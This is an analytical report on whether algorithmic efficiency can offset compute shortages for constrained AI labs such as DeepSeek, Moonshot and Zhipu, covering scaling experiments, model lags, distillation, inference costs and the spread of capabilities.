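The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion per token. Ho points out in the Epoch AI article that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusions about large models depend on "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude.

Small errors in the exponents cause very large errors in the estimated gain when the curves are extrapolated this far. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still agree with the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Varying the exponents another way gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these cases, so this conclusion is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

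The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They adjusted the size of the training updates separately for each design, but better settings for the LSTM might still narrow its gap with the transformer.

Better data is a rival explanation for much of the measured progress. Ho notes that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. He thinks cleaner text, synthetic data and distillation explain much of this gain. In one early case, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Ho also notes that in the year before he wrote, capabilities rose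 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

Within the range of the experiments, there is therefore good evidence that the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers depends on scale. The evidence for how large the gain is in today's models is much weaker, and the study covers no methods introduced after 2023.

### Tests on slightly larger models

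*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by researchers at the University of Chicago, sorts methods into compute-dependent (scale-dependent) and compute-independent (scale-invariant). A compute-independent method helps about equally at every scale. A compute-dependent one helps little or even does harm in small runs, but helps a great deal in large ones. The paper classes transformers, sparse attention, mixture of experts and multi-query attention (which shrinks the cache by sharing keys and values) as compute-dependent, and rotary encoding, layer normalisation (which rescales the model's numbers) and FlashAttention as compute-independent.

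Most of these methods were tested with nanoGPT, a simple program for training models like GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. The compute-equivalent gain compares how many steps the altered and unaltered models needed to reach the same error.

| Method | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
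| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention shortens a training run without reducing the arithmetic it requires, so one would expect a gain of about 1. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

The combined gain of 3.48 shows that a lab can find useful improvements with little compute. But the same methods gave a gain of only 1.80 in a model about twice as large, which seems inconsistent with calling them compute-independent. They may help most early in training. The researchers stopped at 50,000 steps, while full training of the standard nanoGPT model takes about 600,000.

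Sparse attention and multi-query attention went from harmful in the smaller model to nearly neutral in the larger one, as the researchers predicted, but neither shows a gain above 1. These figures don't fit the published errors. In the larger model, both methods reached a lower error than the unaltered model, which by the paper's own definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The reported gains may therefore understate the methods' benefit at that size. With only two model sizes, the experiment can't show what would happen in a model a thousand times larger.

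### What this means for mixture of experts

Mixture of experts saved DeepSeek more training compute than any other method, but if its benefit grows with scale, it would work less well for a lab with a more severe compute shortage.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7- to 11-fold and says that the largest benefits come in runs above 10²³ FLOP. Smaller models benefit less because choosing among experts adds overhead and each expert has less capacity to specialise. Gundlach and colleagues assume a gain of about twofold at every size. Neither group tested the method, so both rely on earlier studies.

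The evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale is weak. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. The sevenfold figure comes from comparing Google's Switch Transformer with an ordinary model of only about 200 million parameters, so large gains may be possible at modest sizes. DeepSeek's own 16-billion-parameter model matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute, a 2.5-fold gain. These comparisons can't establish a trend because they use different baselines.

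Even if the threshold of 10²³ FLOP is right, DeepSeek was well above it, since V3's final run used about 33 times as much compute. The experiments that showed DeepSeek that small experts worked took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so most of the individual runs must have been well below the threshold. The shortage was too mild to stop DeepSeek from discovering the method's value or using it. The same would not be true for a university group with a single server.

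The classification also mixes dependence on equipment with dependence on scale. Mixture of experts counts as compute-dependent partly because of the memory and fast connections it requires. It would require these even if the saving in arithmetic were the same at every scale. A lab with many weak chips might have enough memory for it when a lab with a few excellent chips does not.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson, a co-author of the Chicago study, concludes that the methods that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is a partial exception. Its inventors showed a large advantage with fairly small experiments, but they could not have known from them how much the advantage would grow.

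### Would a shortage change what researchers look for?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs. They illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose a lab has a T of 10. If A rises from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. If A then rises to 20, nothing happens, because the lab has too little compute to use the better algorithms. Only when T also reaches 20 does capability rise, to 400. In such a world, a lab with a fixed supply of chips would eventually stop progressing, however good its researchers were.

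But they also suggest that methods may work better in large runs because researchers developed them while scaling up. When compute is growing quickly, a lab has much more reason to look for methods that will work well in its next, larger model than for better ways to train a model of a fixed, small size. A lasting shortage would change that incentive, and researchers might find methods that make increasingly better use of small runs. This is Acemoglu's idea of directed technical change applied to the scale of training. If it is correct, the historical record understates the efficiency gains researchers could make under a shortage.

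Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. They cite academic labs, which already do some work of this kind. FlashAttention, which came mainly from Stanford University, is an example because it speeds up attention in both small and large models. Its speedup of two to four times is very useful, but far less than the factor of 352 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer at large scale.

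A footnote in the same paper provides some indirect support. It says that the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so this would be rapid progress on a small, fixed target. Elsewhere, Cunningham and colleagues give the small-scale rate in Gundlach's work as only 1.5-fold a year. But they cite no source for the 700-fold figure, and it measures time instead of FLOP, so it may include gains from software that keeps chips busier. The figure also covers three years after Gundlach's study ends.

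The history of the two scaling rules also fits the argument. The Chinchilla rule saves almost no compute in small runs, so researchers who couldn't build large models would have had little reason to look for it. The transformer fits the argument less well. It suits large numbers of chips because it processes all the tokens of a text at once, but it was already useful in the small runs of 2017, so researchers short of compute would have wanted it too.

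DeepSeek has worked under export controls for its whole existence, but there is little sign that scarcity pushed it towards methods for small models. Its best-known methods include mixture of experts and sparse attention, which the Chicago researchers consider compute-dependent. However, this is weak evidence against the argument in Cunningham and colleagues, which concerns a long-term limit on compute that DeepSeek has not faced. DeepSeek was trying to match the best American models and had enough chips for large training runs, which grew from V3 to V4-Pro, so it still had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale.

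A shift in research direction would also help a single constrained lab less than it would help a whole field short of chips. If the new methods work equally well at every scale, better-supplied rivals can adopt them and keep their lead. To narrow the gap, the lab would need methods that save a larger share of compute in small runs than in large ones, or would have to keep its methods secret.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Repeating these measurements over the years could help test their suggestion that scarcity can redirect the search for efficiency gains. If progress in small runs sped up among researchers who lost access to chips, but not among comparable researchers who kept it, that would be good evidence for the suggestion.

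## How large a loss of hardware can efficiency make up?

Suppose a lab loses nine tenths of its chips overnight and never replaces them. Its effective compute falls to a tenth of its old level, and better methods then raise it again. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the lab regains its old level after t years, where gᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln g.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to regain the old level |
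|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 |
| 3-fold before the loss, 1.4-fold after it | 6.6 |

The threefold rate is Epoch AI's older estimate for the whole field. The next two rates come from Cunningham and colleagues and apply to small models, so they may suit a lab that can no longer train large ones.

The first three rows assume that the loss doesn't slow the lab's progress, perhaps because the lab takes all its methods from other labs' papers. The last row assumes that the lab makes every discovery itself with the same staff. With an elasticity of 1, its research output falls to 32 percent. The logarithm of its yearly efficiency gain falls in proportion, so the gain drops from 3-fold to 1.4-fold. Real labs are somewhere in between. If half of the lab's progress (on a logarithmic scale) comes from outside, its efficiency grows about 2.1-fold a year and it needs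 3.2 years to make up the loss.

All these figures also depend on the assumptions that the yearly gain stays constant, the lab cuts every use of compute by the same proportion, and each method saves the same share of compute in small runs as in large ones. If some methods save a larger share in large runs, recovery takes longer.

### Recovery and keeping pace

A lab that recovers in 2.1 years through ordinary progress has not offset any of its loss, because the same progress would have given it ten times its old effective compute if it had kept all its chips. A rival that kept its chips is still ten times ahead, or about 245 times ahead if its hardware also grew 4.6-fold a year.

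To close a tenfold gap in two years, the lab's yearly efficiency gain must be about 3.2 (√10) times its rival's. If the rival's efficiency triples every year, the lab's must rise 9.5-fold a year. That is enough only if the rival's hardware doesn't grow. If the rival's hardware grows 4.6-fold a year while the lab's stays the same, the lab needs a 44-fold efficiency gain every year.

The rival can also copy the lab's methods. Suppose the lab does improve its efficiency 9.5-fold a year but publishes everything, and the rival adopts each method six months later. The lab will never be more than 3.1 times (9.5^0.5) as efficient as the rival. To stay ten times as efficient, it would have to improve 100-fold a year.

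### How far behind are the constrained labs?

Chinese labs have stayed much closer to the leaders than you might expect from this arithmetic. Several groups have measured the gap by asking how many months ago the best American or closed models were as good as the best Chinese or open-weight models are now. (The developer of a closed model sells access but keeps the parameters private.) The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

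Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months in its previous study, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. The method favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations with resampled benchmark scores. If the open-weight model must actually have the higher score, the lag is six months. For Chinese models as a group, Epoch AI gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

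DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the leading models, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4*, whose writers thought it felt further behind. The United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found a larger gap. It tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. So on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

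Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks only ten weeks after Dario Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But those benchmarks did not settle Amodei's claim. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 on hacking tasks, it performed significantly below the newest leading models, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

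In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a longer lag, of up to nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. This appears to be a projection by the outlet, Tom's Hardware, and not a study's result. Measurements on private benchmarks had already shown a similar lag.

### Why benchmarks flatter followers

Those measurements come from *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum post by the developers of a benchmark called WeirdML. For each of 17 benchmarks, the post measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By mid-2026, the lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones.

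The likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. CAISI's results for V4-Pro show the same pattern. The model scored 90 percent against 91 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a public set of science questions, and beat it on a mathematics test. On two benchmarks with non-public questions, it fell far behind, scoring 46 percent against 63 on abstract puzzles and 44 against 60 on a programming task. Distillation may add to the problem, since a model can learn to do well on the kinds of question its developer collected answers to without becoming equally good at everything else.

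| Source | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, January–May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 on average |
| DeepSeek | V4 and the leading models | 3–6 |
| CAISI | V4-Pro and the leading American models | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight and closed, private benchmarks | 8–10 |
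| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber tasks | 6–7 |

Comparing release dates also understates the American lead, because American labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason, though that number is the writer's personal estimate.

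Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to Chinese companies, so they use other firms' copies of the models, which sometimes work less well. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, objects that CAISI and Epoch AI test coding with very simple tools instead of the software the models learned to use in training, and that a few benchmarks have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score. These objections are fair, but the lag would fall back to four months only if they accounted for the whole difference between public and private tests.

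The lag also depends on when one measures it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which leading labs jump ahead with a new kind of method and the others then replicate it. The WeirdML group found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, just after R1 replicated OpenAI's reasoning models, and has grown since. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has also said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

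### What a lag means in compute

The leaders' effective compute grows so quickly that even a very large gap amounts to only a few months. A lag of seven months therefore doesn't show that efficiency has made up for nearly all the missing hardware. If the gap is a factor of q and the leaders' effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a follower with no advantage in efficiency is ln q / ln G years behind.

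| Gap in effective compute | Lag if the leaders grow 13.8-fold a year | Lag if they grow 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 8 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 25 months |
| 16-fold | 13 months | 30 months |

The 13.8-fold rate combines growth in hardware with better algorithms, and the 3-fold rate applies to leaders who have stopped adding chips. At the 13.8-fold rate, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute and the same methods would be 11 months behind. The lag would stay at 11 months only if the lab's own hardware grew as fast as its rival's. If the lab added no chips for a year, the lag would rise to 17 or 18 months.

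The lag can therefore change even if efficiency doesn't. If American labs ran short of electricity and their compute grew more slowly, the same gap in compute would mean a longer lag in months.

IFP has used this relationship to estimate how much Chinese labs gain from American models. According to ChinaTalk, IFP puts the top American labs' AI compute at about 16 times that of Chinese labs, even counting what the latter rent abroad. Based on the historical relation between compute and capability, IFP expects the American labs to lead by about 13 months, which agrees with the table. The actual lead is about half that, and IFP attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation.

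If IFP is right, superior efficiency isn't needed to explain any of the remainder. But its estimate of how much distillation helps rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. If distillation accounted for only three months, something else would have to account for another three and a half, which at 13.8-fold growth corresponds to a twofold advantage in efficiency.

ChinaTalk suggests other candidates, which it groups with distillation under the name "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save effort. A lab that stays a few months behind can use methods that others have already proven, and can buy training data and reinforcement learning environments for a fraction of what the leaders paid. These practices all save compute, but they aren't innovations caused by a shortage.

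Export controls don't account for the entire 16-fold gap either. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Even with unrestricted access to chips, they could hardly have bought as many.

### Estimating the offset from individual models

A more direct test is to compare the training compute of a constrained lab's model with that of an earlier American model of about the same capability. The field's usual progress between the two models would account for some of the saving, so only the rest could be a response to scarcity.

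The table does this for three models. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 come from Epoch AI, which labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. The ratio for R1 rests on Epoch AI's guess that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1. For R1, the months are counted from GPT-4o, the presumed base model of o1, to V3, the base model of R1, because the base models account for most of the compute. Usual progress is given as a range, from 3-fold to 10-fold a year.

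| Model | Compared with | Compute saved | Months later | Usual progress | Factor left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 10-fold | 7 | 1.9–3.8 | 2.6–5.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 11-fold | 6 | 1.7–3.2 | 3.6–6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5 | 6.8-fold | 8 | 2.1–4.6 | 1.5–3.3 |

In each case the saving is larger than the usual progress, which is good evidence that Chinese labs get more out of their final training runs. A comparison of two open-weight models also supports this. Alibaba and OpenAI released them within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, and both had used almost the same training compute, about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it was giving away.

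If DeepSeek had a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and scarcity caused the entire leftover factor for V4-Pro, efficiency would have made up between 5 and 25 percent of the loss. For Kimi K2.5, the same calculation gives 29 to 62 percent. Those figures are less reliable because they assume that K2.5 equals GPT-5, based on mostly public benchmarks. CAISI, which also used private benchmarks, found that it took until V4-Pro, three months after K2.5, to reach GPT-5's level.

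Even these percentages are probably too high, since distillation could explain much or all of the leftover factor. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute a lab needs several-fold, though he calls the evidence patchy. He doubts that distillation, copying and faster innovation together can make up for a tenfold gap, but he doesn't rule it out, since a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

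### Training the next model

These estimates cover only final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues treat training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs, any of which could become the bottleneck, so a large saving in one may help little if a lab is short of another.

For the final run, better architecture can replace a good deal of hardware. Zhipu, for example, had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says the model is late and that new restrictions on renting chips abroad could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design makes it as good as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters,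 about three to four times the size. But this is the company's own claim, and it still wants to train the larger model.

Moonshot offers a rough example of the delay a lab might face if it lost most of its training compute. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that if the company lost all its overseas compute, capacity in China could not make up the shortfall, and the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more. Kimi K4 might then appear around the middle of 2027.

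Research cited by Huxiu suggests that about 70 percent of the main training of Kimi models runs abroad. If so, losing that capacity would leave Moonshot with 30 percent of its training compute, and work that used to take six months would take 20. The company could do only 60 percent of that work in 12 months, so its methods would have to become 1.7 times as efficient to finish the planned model in that time. If efficiency triples each year, the six additional months would bring almost exactly that improvement. Moonshot's estimate therefore doesn't require faster progress than usual. The model would still arrive six months late, and competitors would have moved on by then.

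The effect differs between labs. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic chips. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

### Reinforcement learning and experiments

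Reinforcement learning is the stage of training at which a lab can most easily use somebody else's compute in place of its own. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1's reasoning into a smaller model. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that many tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a four-thousandth of V3's training compute. DeepSeek did this with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which then scored 72.6 percent on a difficult mathematics competition, against 79.8 for R1 itself. On graduate-level science questions it scored 62.1 percent, against 71.5 for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent in mathematics and 33.8 percent in science.

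The larger student model did well partly because Alibaba had already pretrained it, so a lab that distils still needs a capable base model. According to Ho, Nathan Lambert also argues that a model needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings.

This kind of replacement also depends on the leading labs, which can cut it off. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Still, a person familiar with GLM-5.5 told Reuters that such safeguards contributed to its delay. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the safeguards to slow updates to existing models first,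 because they affect post-training. He expects the loss of rented chips to hurt mainly the large pretraining runs.

Experiments are harder to replace. A lab can copy a published method without repeating the failures that led to it, but it has to run its own experiments on questions nobody else has studied. Ho sees one advantage for constrained labs. Their training runs are smaller, so a failed idea costs them less, and they may try bolder methods than a lab with a billion-dollar run. But he notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute.

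### Serving users

Efficiency replaces chips most directly when a model is answering users. If a new design needs a quarter of the chip time for each token, the same chips can produce four times as many tokens without any further discovery. DeepSeek's smaller caches are savings of this kind, and its prices reflect them. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input to V4-Pro but $0.0145 for input already in the cache, a discount of more than 99 percent. For GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, OpenAI charged $0.75 and $0.075, a 90 percent discount.

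The advantage was smaller for whole tasks. CAISI compared the two models' costs on seven benchmarks, counting only problems that both solved. V4-Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Prices include profit margins, so they are an imperfect guide to the compute used. But DeepSeek's techniques did not give it a large or consistent advantage over a small model from a lab with far more chips.

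Efficiency gains also don't end a shortage if demand grows faster. If chip time per token falls to a quarter while users ask for ten times as many tokens, the lab needs 2.5 times as many chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of inference compute worldwide. In China, DeepSeek's peak-hour pricing is a mild form of rationing. A Chinese technology blogger whom ChinaTalk translated in April thought a lack of inference compute had held back Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which he considered an excellent model.

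A shortage of chips for serving users reduces a lab's sales and can also slow the training of its next model, even if the lab has enough chips for the training run itself. RAND points out that running models on a large scale produces synthetic data and the repeated interactions that labs use to refine reasoning.

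## What happens to the spread of AI capabilities when supply recovers?

A lab that learned to save compute during a shortage keeps its methods when chips become available again. Labs that read its papers also have those methods, and they may have had enough chips all along. Who gains most from the recovery depends on how efficiency and hardware combine and how freely the methods spread.

### The access effect and the performance effect

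Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model. An actor invests i dollars in training compute. The function f_h converts the money into FLOP and depends on the price and speed of hardware. The function f_a converts the FLOP into performance p and depends on the quality of the algorithms:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys higher performance. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.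 Pilz and colleagues took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to training data.

To show how a capability spreads, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large lab, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. At first none of them can afford to train a model with the capability. As efficiency improves, training becomes affordable first for the large lab, then for the company, and then for the individual or small group.

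Suppose, using invented figures, that the capability costs $3 billion today and the cost falls threefold each year. A lab that spends $1 billion gets it after one year, a company that spends $100 million after 3.1 years, and a university group that spends $1 million after 7.3 years. By then, the lab's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $3 trillion at the start. The university group has caught up with the lab's old model, but the lab still has 1,000 times as much effective compute.

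### Why leaders usually stay ahead

The model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant and that all actors get each new method at the same time. Each efficiency gain then multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor, so the ratios between actors don't change.

A ceiling on useful performance can let followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now barely improves them. Diminishing returns have a milder effect. Suppose a model's distance from its lowest possible error shrinks as the 0.1 power of effective compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is always 1.26 times as far from that minimum. If efficiency rises 1,000-fold, both distances halve, and so does the gap between the two models.

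Even a small difference can be valuable. Tucker and colleagues point out that a large company earns more than a small one from the same improvement, because it has more customers. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, Pilz and colleagues expect a slight advantage to bring large rewards.

The gap also changes if methods spread unequally. Suppose a leader and a follower each find methods that double efficiency every year. If the follower publishes its methods and the leader doesn't, the leader's efficiency can rise fourfold a year and the follower's only twofold. This resembles the current situation, since DeepSeek publishes in detail and the leading American companies mostly don't. Unequal spread helps the follower only if the follower has methods that the leader can't use or gains less from.

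Leaders have also raised their spending faster than others. Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million and that GPT-4, three years later, reportedly cost up to $100 million.

### A worked recovery

In this model, better algorithms improve performance at every level of spending, while more chips let a lab move to a higher level of spending. A university group that could never afford a large cluster benefits from published methods during the shortage, but it gains little more when supply recovers, because the recovery mainly helps the lab that was short of chips.

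Suppose such a lab has 10 units of hardware and an efficiency of 1, so its effective compute is 10. It loses nine tenths of its chips for two years and then gets them all back. The table shows three possible rates of efficiency growth during the shortage. The 1.4-fold rate is the earlier estimate for a lab that makes all its own discoveries and whose research slows because it can't run enough experiments.

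| Yearly efficiency gain in the shortage | Effective compute just before chips return | Just after | If there had been no shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, as usual | 9 | 90 | 90 |
| 1.4-fold, because research slowed | 2 | 20 | 90 |
| 4-fold, because scarcity spurred innovation | 16 | 160 | 90 |

The last case is the only one in which the lab ends up ahead of where it would have been without the shortage. All three gains look large when measured from the lowest point, when the lab had 1 unit of effective compute. In the first case, the lab has 90 times as much after the recovery, even though the shortage contributed nothing.

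At the usual threefold rate, the lab in the second case is about 17 months behind where it would have been. In the third case it is about six months ahead, but it had far less effective compute during the two years of the shortage than it would otherwise have had. The extra innovation multiplies its effective compute by 1.8 (160 divided by 90). If the methods behind that gain only help on weak chips, the lab loses the advantage when it gets better ones. If they work on any chip and the lab has published them, its rivals can get the same gain.

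The example also assumes that the lab would not have bought any more chips in those two years. If its hardware had grown 4.6-fold a year without the shortage, its effective compute would have reached about 1,900. Even in the most favourable case, the lab would have less than a tenth of that after getting back its original 10 units. To catch up in that case, it would need about 119 units of hardware, a little over half of the 212 it would otherwise have had.

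### How far the methods and models have spread

DeepSeek's published methods have spread quickly among labs that also publish. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, uses a design close to DeepSeek-V3's, with latent attention and many small experts. Zhipu's GLM-5 of February 2026 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which had appeared in a DeepSeek model five months earlier. DeepSeek in turn adopted the Muon optimiser after Moonshot showed that it worked for large models. American labs rarely disclose their designs, so it is harder to trace which methods they have adopted.

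Most users never need the methods, since they can download a finished model. Pilz and colleagues treat this as a separate way for capabilities to spread, because it removes the cost of training. Users still bear the cost of running the model. At 4 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H100s. More chips would therefore help these models spread even among people who never train one.

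American cloud companies have made it easier for American firms to use Chinese models. Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 to their customers within about ten days of its release. Zhipu now sells its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). This availability doesn't show how much of their work American firms do with Chinese models.

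Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world. They also cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

### How fast the cost of catching up falls

A rate of algorithmic progress can describe either catch-up progress or frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable models that comes from better methods. Catch-up may be faster, because followers can train on the leaders' outputs and know in advance that the goal is achievable.

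MIRI's estimate for 2023 to 2025 measures catch-up progress by tracking the lowest training compute used to reach each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The median rate across those scores is 16-fold, and the weighted average is about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the post's author settled on 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Two Alibaba models illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later, after training with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh as much. That corresponds to about a 46-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and it generated about seven times as many tokens on the benchmarks. MIRI estimates that running the tests cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. Higher running costs therefore offset some of the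 saving in training, which matters if chips for serving users are scarce.

The results also vary by score, from about 2-fold a year to 30,000-fold. The trend line for the 30,000-fold case starts with xAI's Grok-3, which used a great deal of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less about a week later, but algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Because the method looks for the lowest compute at each score, underestimating a model's compute can set the trend, while overestimating it usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year, mainly because the figures for a couple of models were wrong.

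MIRI's index may also favour newer models, because their developers trained them for the kinds of task it contains. The author considers training on other models' outputs a legitimate part of catching up. That is reasonable for measuring how capabilities spread, but the resulting gains depend on the leading labs and are not evidence of better algorithms.

MIRI forecast that by the end of September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, using only about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The upper end of its 80 percent interval was 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Flash took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above that limit, though a smaller model from another lab could have met it.

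The rate is much lower for a small model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The post roughly divides this into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips better, and 8 from better data. Its author says he is no expert and did not check the details, but if he is roughly right, algorithms account for only part of the fall.

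The rate of efficiency gains strongly affects how long a capability stays exclusive. An actor with a hundredth of the leader's training budget would need 4.2 years to match today's leading model if efficiency improved threefold a year, but only 1.5 years if it improved 20-fold. Pilz and colleagues see this interval as time to prepare defences against dangerous capabilities. They doubt it will always be enough, because attack may be much easier than defence in some fields, such as biotechnology.

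### What slows the spread

Secrecy limits how fast methods spread. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave almost no such information. According to Pilz and colleagues, secret methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them, or another lab discovers them independently.

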